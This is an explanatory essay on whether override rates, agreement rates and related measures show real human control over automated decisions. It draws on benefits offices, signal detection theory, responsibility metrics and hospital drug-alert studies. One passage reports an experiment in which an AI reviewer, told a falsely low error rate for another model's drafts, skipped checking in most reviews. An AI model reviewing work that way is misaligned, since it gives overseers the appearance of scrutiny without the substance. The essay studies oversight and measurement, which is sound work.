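# Override and intervention rates as measures of real human control

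## What is the difference between making a decision and approving one?

In many automated systems, a person has final authority. A caseworker signs off a benefit award that software has calculated, a safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving test car, and a programmer approves commands before an AI agent runs them. Regulators and companies rely on these people to catch mistakes. To judge whether they do, organisations usually count rejected recommendations, takeovers at the wheel or minutes of review per case. The best-known measure is the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that people replace or reject.

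Suppose a benefits officer receives 1,000 machine recommendations a week, each to grant or refuse a claim, and changes 30 of them. Her override rate is 3 per cent. If she works 40 hours and does nothing else, she has an average of 2.4 minutes for each claim. These figures do not show whether she decides the claims or only approves the recommendations. Her override rate would be the same if she compared every file with the claimant's documents and found 30 mistakes, or if she confirmed the recommendations a page at a time and changed 30 because those claimants happened to telephone.

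The difference lies in the 970 claims she left alone. She decided them if the outcome depended on her own judgement, so that she would have answered differently had the recommendation been wrong, but she merely approved them if she would have signed regardless. A tally of what she did gives only indirect evidence of what she would have done with a wrong recommendation.

Poland's job centres used an arrangement like this from 2014. Software used 24 data points to sort each unemployed person into one of three groups, which determined the help that person could apply for, and a clerk could accept or refuse the result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas, reports early statistics suggesting that clerks overrode just under 1 result in 100. They rarely did so mostly because they lacked the time to consider cases in detail, but also because they feared repercussions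 from supervisors. The national figure combines many areas where the computer in effect had the final say with others where clerks treated its score as one part of a broader assessment.

### Who has to act, and when

An intervention is any human action that changes what a running system does. Its form depends on how the person and the machine divide the work.

In the benefits office, the system recommends and an officer decides, so nothing takes effect until she acts. When she intervenes, she overrides the system by replacing or rejecting its recommendation. She can also change only part of it, such as the amount or the start date. Offices have to choose whether a small edit like this counts as an override, so two offices with identical habits can report different rates. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the person's decision matches the system's output, and in the officer's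 week it was 97 per cent. Agreement does not necessarily mean that she deferred to the system, since she may have reached the same answer by herself.

Other machines, such as a factory robot with a stop button or a test car with a safety driver, act unless someone stops them. Interventions in these systems are stops, takeovers and corrections made while the system runs. Developers of self-driving cars count disengagements, which are the times a test vehicle leaves autonomous mode because of a failure or because the driver takes over. The record is the same whether a driver watches closely and sees nothing wrong or is looking at her phone.

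A machine may also work alone and request human help in uncertain cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, recommends this for welfare claims in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Its example is a system that alerts an official when, for instance, income records conflict with the income a claimant declared. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a statistical version. The program produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It proceeds if the set contains one answer, and a person chooses if there are several. Remote assistance for driverless taxis is a looser form of this, in which an off-site worker advises a vehicle that requests help.

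In these systems, a person intervenes by replying to the cases the machine refers to them. The number of replies therefore depends heavily on the level of uncertainty at which the designers set the machine to refer a case, and no one reviews the mistakes it makes with high confidence. The EDPS adds that a system may register high uncertainty and still carry on if no one built in a way to hand the case to a person.

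A handover can also come too late to be useful. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites sixteen cases, found by the US road-safety regulator, in which Tesla's Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before a collision, so a human was formally driving on impact.

Legal writers describe a person who takes part in an individual automated decision as "in the loop", and some reserve "on the loop" for a person who supervises the process. Crootof and colleagues deliberately count people in the loop even when they are in no position to do the job, because lawmakers so often put such people there. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), by contrast, reserves "human intervention" for someone with the competence and authority to change the output. Nominal involvement, in which a person formally approves the outcome but has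 no real influence on it, fits Crootof and colleagues' definition but not the 2025 paper's.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses "intervention" even more broadly, to include retraining or redesigning the system as well as correcting single outputs. An officer who notices a pattern of bad refusals and gets the supplier to fix the model has changed thousands of future decisions. Her override count will not include those changes and will probably fall.

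### What a person needs in order to decide

Lists of the conditions for real decision-making differ more in wording than in substance. The four conditions given by Sterz and colleagues are causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In everyday terms, the requirements that recur across lists are authority, information, time, competence and willingness to disagree.

Authority means that the officer can change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference, such as pressing a broken stop button or entering something that nobody in the office acts on. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash.

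The officer has to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, also calls for assessors to be free to weigh relevant facts that the algorithm never had. In one of its examples, an address field is empty because the person has a protected address, which an algorithm could misread. In another, a misplaced comma makes an ordinary sum look like fraud. An officer who sees only the algorithm's inputs and output has little chance of spotting either problem.

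How much time a reviewer needs depends on the question. The EDPS points out that judging whether a photograph shows a driving offence takes longer than checking that it shows someone driving. The benefits officer's 2.4 minutes could be plenty to spot a missing signature but far too little to assess a disputed household income. Sterz and colleagues note that extreme time pressure also reduces the reviewer's authority, because a person can hardly use an override that is available for only a split second.

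They leave competence out of their definition because they think it works through the other conditions. A competent person is more likely to know what matters in a case and to use her powers well. Competence still matters when hiring or training reviewers.

Willingness to differ is the hardest to define, because it includes both wanting to catch errors and being able to sustain the effort. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after each override may hold back when they lack a clear explanation. The Dutch authority imagines a recruiter who leaves an interview convinced that an applicant lacks leadership, then begins to doubt himself because an algorithm rated the applicant 9.

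People who approve a system's decisions are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. It can lead them to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act on a problem when the system raises no alarm. The bias need not come from laziness, since it is reasonable to turn to other work when a system is nearly always right. After a long run without bad consequences, people may stop checking altogether.

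The scheme of Sterz and colleagues has caught on. The EDPS adopts it, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects it to the design of jobs and interfaces. That is agreement about a definition, and it does not establish that people who meet the conditions catch more errors. A count of overrides touches the conditions only here and there:

| Condition | What a count of overrides could reflect |
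|---|---|
| Authority | A change that takes effect shows that the option worked in that case. A count of zero leaves the matter open. |
| Information | Nothing directly, since the count does not record what the officer read or knew. |
| Time | Nothing directly. Review times, if the software keeps them, limit how much she can have read. |
| Competence | Something, but only after someone has checked whether her changes were right. |
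| Willingness to differ | Some changes show some willingness. Their absence may mean reluctance, or a week without errors. |

### The policies that put a person there

Governments have required human involvement much more readily than they have checked for these conditions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance, and material on American risk scores for criminal defendants and for reports of child neglect. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, much as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines the word precisely. Green draws three demands from them: the person must be able to disagree with the algorithm,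 must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information without leaning on the recommendation.

Green objects that all three approaches assume an ability people often lack. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do depart from risk scores, but often to detain defendants the tool had recommended for release. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning, a popular remedy, has in some experiments increased trust in recommendations that were wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Green traces the difficulty to a mismatch the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which an organisation brings in a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check the machine.

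Green also argues that requiring human oversight that does not work gives agencies a false sense of security and shifts responsibility from the managers who chose the system to the employee who signs. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and said the technology had not failed. Green would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to submit the justification to public review before using the system. He is also skeptical of calls for more overrides. If officials trust an algorithm only if people often overrule it, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

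The evidence is less uniform than Green's conclusion suggests. He cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of the screening tool's errors, and he calls the scope for improvement an open empirical question. Sterz and colleagues find mixed results in the same literature, including cases where operators identified a system's mistakes. Green's survey is therefore a good reason not to assume that a reviewer is effective, but a weaker reason to assume that she can't be, so each office has to be examined individually.

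### Why the counts became the evidence

An agency that checks whether its officers are really making the decisions usually starts with the data it has. Case-management software often stores both the recommendation and the final decision, which makes the override rate easy to calculate. Managers can compare it across officers, offices and months without knowing which decisions were right. To find that out, the agency has to have a second reviewer redo the cases or wait for outcomes that may never appear, since a claimant whom the office wrongly refused may give up. To learn whether officers had enough information, someone has to observe them at work.

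People have used override rates both to defend and to question claims of human control. Green reports that developers of risk scores cite overrides as proof that their tools do not replace human judgement, while European guidance warns that too much agreement may legally make a decision solely automated. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS comments that such a figure may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about independent judgement. The law firm DLA Piper now advises organisations to record overrides and analyse patterns of disagreement.

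Correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles, including protecting the dignity of those affected, carrying accountability and slowing a process down. An officer could fill any of these three without changing any recommendations. When the purpose is correction, the override rate is at least relevant, but it depends on both how often the machine is wrong and how the person responds to right and wrong outputs, so many combinations would produce 30 changes in 1,000.

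## What can an override rate show by itself?

Three quantities determine the benefits officer's override rate. The machine error rate, *e*, is the share of recommendations that are wrong. The catch rate, *h*, is the share of wrong recommendations that she overrides, and the false override rate, *f*, is the share of correct recommendations that she overrides. Every override falls on either a wrong recommendation or a correct one. The wrong ones she overrides make up *e·h* of her caseload and the correct ones make up (1 − *e*)·*f*, so her override rate *r* is

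*r* = *e·h* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

An office that logs overrides knows *r* but none of the three quantities on the right. It cannot work out *h* unless it learns *e* and *f* in some other way.

Each claim in her office can only be granted or refused, so overriding a wrong recommendation corrects it and overriding a correct one introduces a mistake. The share of claims that are wrong after her review is *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)·*f*. The table shows three reviewers who each override 3 per cent of 1,000 recommendations.

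| Reviewer | *e* | *h* | *f* | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 3% | 100% | 0% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 970 | 0 |
| Weak, with a worse machine | 20% | 10% | 1.25% | 20 of 200 | 10 of 800 | 190 |
| Clicks at random | 3% | 3% | 3% | about 1 of 30 | about 29 of 970 | about 58 |

The perfect reviewer leaves no errors. The weak reviewer makes almost no difference, leaving 190 errors where the machine alone would have made 200. The random clicker almost doubles the number of errors, because about 29 out of 30 of her changes overturn a correct recommendation.

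Review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. An office could test this with fairly little work by having someone re-examine the 30 changed claims. That check would identify the random clicker, but it would make the weak reviewer look better than she is, because 20 of her 30 changes were right and the check would miss the 180 mistakes among the 970 claims she left unchanged.

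Epidemiologists use the same equation when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The share of people who test positive includes both true cases that the test detects and healthy people it wrongly flags. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* solves the equation for the true rate, which in the symbols used here gives *e* = (*r* − *f*)/(*h* − *f*). This formula requires values of *h* and *f* from another source, such as a test in which someone deliberately plants known errors. It is undefined when *h* equals *f*, because the denominator is zero. This is the case for the random clicker, whose overrides carry no information about how often the machine is wrong.

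### Ability and readiness to object

The catch rate and the false override rate tend to rise and fall together. An officer who objects whenever something looks odd will catch more mistakes and also overturn more correct recommendations. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well she can tell right outputs from wrong ones and how readily she objects. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who supervise AI. They call the ability "sensitivity" and the tendency to report an error, given how strong the evidence of one seems, "response bias".

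The theory assumes that each claim arouses some degree of suspicion in the officer. Wrong recommendations arouse more on average, but some look ordinary, and some correct ones look strange. The simplest version represents the levels of suspicion for the two groups as overlapping bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The officer overrides whenever her suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion. If she raises it, both *h* and *f* fall.

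Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas, in which *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve:

*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]

A higher *c* means a reviewer is less ready to object. The random clicker has a *d′* of 0, and would still have 0 if she clicked ten times as often. The weak reviewer's *d′* is just under 1, so she has some ability to spot errors.

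Pressure can change an officer's criterion without changing her sensitivity. Suppose the machine is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and the officer has a *d′* of 2. At first she catches 50 per cent of the machine's errors and wrongly overrides 2.3 per cent of its correct decisions, so in 1,000 claims she makes about 70 overrides, of which 50 are right. Her manager then asks for a written justification for each override, and she starts to object only when she is very sure. Her catch rate falls to 16 per cent and her false override rate to 0.1 per cent, but her *d′* is still 2. She now makes about 17 overrides, and the errors left after review rise from about 70 to 85. Her manager may see an improvement, because nearly all her overrides are now right, compared with about 70 per cent before.

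Reluctance to object can also be sensible. A formula in Douer and Meyer (2019), *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, gives the best threshold for someone who wants to minimise the cost of mistakes. Applied to overrides, it means that the officer should object only if what she sees is at least

((1 − *e*)/*e*) × (cost of a false override ÷ cost of a missed error)

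times as likely with a wrong recommendation as with a correct one. If the two mistakes cost the same, the figure is 4 for a machine that is wrong 20 per cent of the time and about 32 for one that is wrong 3 per cent of the time. If a missed error is ten times as costly, 32 drops to about 3. The right readiness to object therefore depends on the machine and the stakes as well as on the reviewer.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical diagnostic tool that is right for 90 per cent of patients, overseen by doctors who are right for 80 per cent, and raises the question of how often the doctors could tell its correct diagnoses from its wrong ones. If there are two possible diagnoses, the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, and they override it whenever they disagree, then among 100 patients they would correct 8 of the tool's 10 errors and replace 18 of its 90 correct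 diagnoses with wrong ones. Twenty patients would end up with the wrong diagnosis, twice as many as if the doctors had never overridden the tool.

An experiment by Benk and Miller supports the distinction between ability and readiness. They had 290 people look at sets of 16 words and judge whether a given theme was present. Some people received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. This group required less evidence before declaring a theme present than people who worked without AI, but the type of help had no significant effect on sensitivity or accuracy. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but did not differ in how much evidence they required. The experiment is only indirect evidence about oversight, because it measured how people judged themes, not how well they caught the AI's mistakes.

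Habit may have a similar effect when errors are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments that varied how often a target appeared, for example in 2 per cent of images or in 50 per cent. When targets were rare, people missed more of them and raised fewer false alarms, as they would with a higher criterion. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* found that sensitivity also fell, but far less than the criterion changed. Someone who reviews an accurate machine is in a similar position, although reading a case file is not much like searching an image.

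Ability and readiness are not always separate, because people who expect no errors may also stop looking for them. In the eye-movement research, searchers looked at fewer objects when targets were rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that checked briefs drafted by another model. When the experimenter told it that the drafter's error rate was 3 per cent and the true rate was 30 per cent, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When it had the true rate, it looked something up every time. An officer who skips the documents in this way becomes less able to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, as well as less ready to override, because she no longer has the evidence she needs. Her override rate would fall whether she had lost readiness alone or both.

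Measuring sensitivity requires both *h* and *f*. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on tests of how well people work with AI, points out that scoring only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, since someone who rejected everything would get full marks. It therefore recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and counting how many of those true statements people wrongly change.

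*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets, with more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, people rejected its advice 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong and 66 per cent of the time if it was right. These rates imply a *d′* of only about 0.4, which means that people were very ready to stand by their own answers but not good at telling when they should.

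An organisation has to define some kinds of error before it can measure them. Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors, as well as inaccurate ones, and note that detecting unfairness requires choosing a standard. A recruiter who overrides a ranking may have caught an error under one definition of fairness and created one under another. The same log of overrides would therefore give different values of *e*, *h* and *f* depending on the definition used.

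### Douer and Meyer's responsibility measure

A different approach is to measure how far a person's actions depend on the machine, without asking whether either is right. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a score between 0 and 1 for the human's unique share in determining what happens. When a machine recommends an action and a person makes the final choice, the score is

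Resp = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*)

*X* is the person's action, *Y* is the machine's output, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit. The denominator measures how uncertain the officer's action is before the recommendation is known, and the numerator measures how uncertain it is afterward. She scores 0 if her decision can always be predicted from the recommendation, and 1 if the recommendation doesn't help predict it.

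Suppose the machine recommends granting half of the claims and refusing half, and the officer follows each kind of recommendation 97 per cent of the time. Without the recommendation, her decision is as hard to predict as a coin toss, so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. With it, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.97 log₂ 0.97 − 0.03 log₂ 0.03 ≈ 0.19 bits

Her score is therefore about 0.19. The random clicker gets the same score, as do the perfect and weak reviewers if their overrides are spread evenly over grants and refusals. The calculation uses only how often each action follows each recommendation, not whether the action was correct.

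The score measures only independence from the machine, and only in a narrow sense. Someone who ignored the machine and tossed a coin for every claim would score 1. An officer who worked out every claim for herself and always agreed with the machine would score 0, the same as someone who copied it. An officer who reversed every recommendation would also score 0, because her actions would be perfectly predictable from the recommendations.

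The mix of cases also affects the score. If the machine recommended granting 90 per cent of claims, and the officer still followed 97 per cent of its recommendations to grant and 97 per cent of those to refuse, her score would rise to about 0.36. Her decisions would be easier to predict, so the same 3 per cent of departures would account for a larger share of the uncertainty about them. Offices with different caseloads therefore can't compare their scores directly.

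Douer and Meyer's own experiments show that a higher score can go with worse decisions. In the 2019 paper, 60 students played quality inspectors and judged whether rectangles of varying height came from a "defective" group, with help from a red or green signal. The researchers controlled how well the students and the signal could each tell the groups apart (their sensitivity, *d′*). Students with poor information (*d′* of 1) and an accurate signal (*d′* of 2.3) should have followed the signal closely and scored 12 per cent, but they scored 46 per cent. Their combined sensitivity with the signal was 2.0, lower than the signal's alone, so they would have done better by copying it every time. In a second experiment with 30 students, the excess was almost the same.

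The measure was designed to answer a different question, how much a person contributes when a machine is far more capable. In the 2018 paper, Douer and Meyer model an autonomous weapon whose operator can approve or abort each attack. If the operator shares the designers' priorities and acts rationally, the score drops below 20 per cent once the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's. Like Green, they warn that a rule requiring human involvement may achieve little, but in their model the operator scores low by sensibly relying on the machine's better information, not through negligence.

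In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) judge the quality of a single action with a measure separate from their entropy score. It rates how reasonable a choice was by comparing its expected benefit with that of the best option, given what the person knew at the time. An investigator has to reconstruct what the person knew and put values on the outcomes, and an override log contains neither that information nor those values. Douer and Meyer also advise calculating the entropy score only over periods when behaviour is stable, since learning or fatigue can change how much a person contributes.

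### What the rate is good for

An override rate is more informative when an office also knows roughly how often the machine is wrong. Each override corrects at most one error, so the share of errors an officer catches is at most *r/e*, her override rate divided by the machine's error rate. If the machine is wrong in 20 per cent of cases and she overrides 3 per cent, she catches at most 15 per cent of its errors, and at least 170 mistakes remain in every 1,000 claims. If instead the machine is wrong in 3 per cent of cases and she overrides 20 per cent, she overturns at least 170 correct recommendations in every 1,000 claims.

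*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, proposes checking human reviewers by comparing their override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". That is slightly too strong, since a reviewer may read every case carefully but lack the knowledge to see what is wrong. In both cases, the organisation gets no corrections from the reviewer.

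The rate can also help compare people who do the same work. If an office assigns claims to its officers at random, the machine should be wrong about equally often for each of them. A large gap between an officer who overrides 1 per cent and one who overrides 6 per cent must then come from how they respond. The gap does not show who is doing better, because the second officer may be catching more errors or overturning more correct recommendations. To find out, someone has to review a sample of both officers' claims, including those they did not override. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise recommends combining correction rates with reviews of individual cases, since a high rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. For the same reason, a sudden change in one officer's rate is worth investigating, whether it follows a software update or a new manager.

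Small numbers of overrides make all these comparisons less reliable. If two officers both have a true override rate of 3 per cent and each handles 300 claims, either could easily record anything from 4 to 15 overrides by chance. Ranking them on those counts would mostly reflect luck.

A count of zero overrides is also weaker evidence than it looks. An officer whose true override rate is 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of making no overrides in 300 independent cases. As a rule of thumb, after *n* cases without an event, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. *Counting the Bandages* applies the same reasoning to errors in AI drafts and estimates from 140 error-free briefs that the error rate is below 2.1 per cent.

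The significance of the officer's 300 cases without an override depends on how often her machine is wrong. If it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, she very probably catches less than 10 per cent of its errors, and her office has good reason to worry. If it is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, she could still be a perfect reviewer, because there is a 5 per cent chance that the 300 cases contained no errors.

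## Does a high override rate mean that people are in charge?

Hospital doctors override their prescribing software far more often than the benefits officer overrides hers. The software warns them when an order looks dangerous, and they dismiss most of the warnings. Unlike the officer, a doctor makes her decision before the software advises against it. If she overrides the warning, her original decision stands, whether she considered the warning or never read it.

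### How an alert fires

*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes the drug alert system at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore. When a doctor signed an order, the software used a commercial drug database to check it against the patient's other medicines and recorded allergies. If she ordered the blood thinner warfarin for someone already taking it, she saw a duplicate warning in a pop-up window. If the patient also had a recorded allergy to warfarin and took a drug that interferes with warfarin, all three warnings appeared together, in the same font and colour. To continue, she had to click either "Erase Order", which counted as accepting the alerts, or "Override", which placed the order.

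These two buttons gave a crude record of what doctors did. A doctor who heeded the warning by keeping the new drug and stopping the old one counted as overriding it, because the software did not track changes to the old drug. A doctor who erased the order and then entered it again counted as accepting the warning. Prescribing a risky combination and watching the patient closely is often the sensible response, but it also counts as an override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 studies, lists "will monitor" as one of the two most common reasons that clinicians give for overriding.

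Most alerts are irrelevant because the software applies general rules and uses little information about the patient. The Baltimore system warned of a duplicate whenever the patient had received the same drug in the past 24 hours, even for drugs that doctors commonly reorder more than once a day. Other systems warn about interactions with skin creams, or treat a past stomach upset from a drug as an allergy. At the teaching hospital in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, about half of the "very severe" interaction alerts were for the same combination of two types of blood thinner. The software there raised false alarms partly because it checked for interactions over too long a period, and partly because it ignored measurements such as the patient's heart rhythm.

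Even a real drug interaction rarely harms anyone. In *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, Baysari, Li and colleagues had pharmacists examine more than 2,000 patient charts from five Australian hospitals. The pharmacists found 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200, or about 1 in 186, led to harm.

### Twenty years of high rates

Heleen van der Sijs, who led the introduction of prescribing software at a Rotterdam hospital, began studying overrides after doctors there admitted that they often overrode alerts without reading them. In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), she and her colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of alerts. The full review, reprinted in van der Sijs (2009), *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, includes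 one exception, a hospital where doctors overrode only 27 per cent of serious overdose warnings.

The range has hardly changed since. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled the available studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8 per cent of drug interaction alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent. For allergy alerts in hospitals, *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a 2026 review, reports override rates repeatedly above 90 per cent. In the two Saudi hospitals covered by *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, the software produced more than three alerts for every medicine ordered for an inpatient, and staff overrode 95 per cent of all alerts.

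### Grading overrides from the patient's chart

To find out whether doctors were right to dismiss a warning, researchers usually have pharmacists or physicians read the patient's chart. These reviewers first agree on criteria for each type of alert, based on published guidelines and their own clinical experience. For instance, they may accept an override if the patient has taken the drug before without trouble. In the studies that Poly and colleagues examined, reviewers agreed with each other very closely, which shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be too lenient or too strict.

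The results vary widely. The table compares two of the studies that Poly and colleagues include. One covered outpatient clinics from 2009 to 2011, and the other covered intensive-care patients in 2016 and 2017.

| Type of alert | Clinics: overridden | Clinics: overrides judged appropriate | Intensive care: overridden | Intensive care: overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 84% | 83% |
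| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 92% | 82% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 97% | 88% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 2% | 14% |

Clinicians in intensive care overrode nearly all the kidney alerts and were usually right, while those in the clinics overrode fewer and were usually wrong. Much of the difference came from the alerts themselves. About half of the graded kidney overrides in intensive care concerned electrolytes such as potassium, and those warnings had little clinical importance.

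The 12 per cent figure for interactions in the clinics calls for some caution. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* graded 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts from primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, also between 2009 and 2011. It sampled the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and still found 68 per cent of their overrides appropriate. Some of the rest involved drug combinations that could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage the heart. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2 per cent to over 90 per cent across studies, which is too wide to support any general statement about how well doctors override alerts.

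The intensive-care study also looked for harm. Two pharmacists graded 2,448 overrides as appropriate or inappropriate, and reviewers who did not see the grades judged whether the drug had injured the patient. They found definite or possible harm after 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Inappropriate overrides were therefore riskier, but 52 of the 56 harms were only possible, and many were abnormal heart-rhythm readings rather than illnesses that anyone noticed. Two older studies that van der Sijs cites suggest that responding more carefully to alerts would have prevented few injuries. Preventable harm followed 0.8 per cent of overrides in one and none in the other.

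Chart review has a further weakness as a test of human control, because a doctor can correctly override an alert without having thought about it. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 alerts are irrelevant. One doctor reads them all, overrides those 900 and acts on the other 100. Another overrides 900 at random without reading any, dismissing about 810 irrelevant alerts and 90 that matter. Both have an override rate of 90 per cent. Reviewers who graded only the overrides would approve all of the first doctor's and about 90 per cent of the second's, so the second doctor would also appear careful.

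The alerts that the two doctors accepted distinguish them much better. All 100 alerts that the first doctor accepted were relevant, but only about 10 of those the second accepted were. Few studies grade accepted alerts, but *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* did so for 20 medicines whose alerts doctors often overrode. Reviewers examined 200 overridden alerts and 182 that were not overridden, and judged only 28 of the 382 clinically relevant. Even if all 28 were among the alerts that were not overridden, the other 154 in that group were irrelevant. Accepting an alert was therefore no better a sign of good judgement than overriding one, at least for these medicines.

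### Alert fatigue

Researchers use "alert fatigue" to mean that people who see too many irrelevant warnings start dismissing the important ones too. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become automatic, so that clinicians miss alerts that could have prevented harm. In one survey that van der Sijs cites, 22 per cent of British general practitioners admitted overriding drug interaction alerts without checking them.

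A busy doctor clicks "Override" by reflex because it lets her get on with her work, so her inattention produces a high override rate. In the benefits office, and for someone reviewing an AI agent's requests, the quickest response is to approve, so the same inattention produces a low rate.

Doctors can become less attentive to warnings without becoming indifferent to whether they are correct. At a New York hospital in van der Sijs's review, doctors overrode 68 per cent of warnings about doses for patients with poor kidney function, and 48 per cent of the warnings that were correct. According to the review, a little over a third of alerts in studies of this kind were false. At that share, the doctors must have dismissed nearly every false warning for the overall rate to reach 68 per cent, so they could clearly tell false warnings from correct ones. In the earlier equation, their catch rate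 *h* was close to 100 per cent and their false override rate *f* was 48 per cent. Some of their overrides of correct warnings may have been sound, since a warning can be correct and the drug still be the patient's best option.

Fatigue is hard to establish because few researchers define what would count as evidence of it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found a working definition in only one of 22 systematic reviews. They argue that a high override rate alone does not establish fatigue. Fatigue is more likely if clinicians override every type of alert about equally often. If they override one type much more than another, they may be misjudging that type, or its design may be poor. The intensive-care clinicians in the table, who overrode 97 per cent of kidney alerts but 2 per cent of age alerts, do not fit the pattern of overriding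 every alert by reflex.

Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline. An older finding shows why the word "appropriate" is needed. At a Boston hospital, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from about 50 to 75 per cent over five years. Doctors may have stopped reading the alerts, or the software may have produced more false ones as patients' allergy lists grew longer and less accurate. It is impossible to tell which from the trend without knowing whether each response was appropriate.

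### What happened when hospitals cut the alerts

If false alarms use up doctors' attention, removing them should improve the response to the rest. In January 2014 the Baltimore hospital switched off all its interaction alerts of "intermediate" severity and kept only the severe ones. The share of orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6 to 16.0 per cent, but the share of those orders that staff erased rose only from 5.3 to 7.4 per cent. The hospital had also hoped that staff would pay more attention to other warnings, but among orders with a single alert, acceptance of duplicate warnings stayed at 7.7 per cent and that of allergy warnings fell from 21.4 to 17.9 per cent.

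Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent, but *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* acknowledges that this need not reflect any change in behaviour. The earlier figure included both intermediate and severe alerts, and doctors may always have accepted more of the severe ones. Removing the alerts that people override most will raise the average acceptance rate even if everyone responds as before.

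A Dutch trial measured what patients received rather than how doctors responded to alerts. Nine intensive care units introduced, in random order, a system that warned only about drug interactions that were high-risk in intensive care. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) reports that patients received 12 per cent fewer high-risk combinations, were monitored better when such combinations were unavoidable, and spent less time in intensive care. Four of the nine units had not used interaction alerts before, so the result combines the effect of better alerts with the effect of having any at all.

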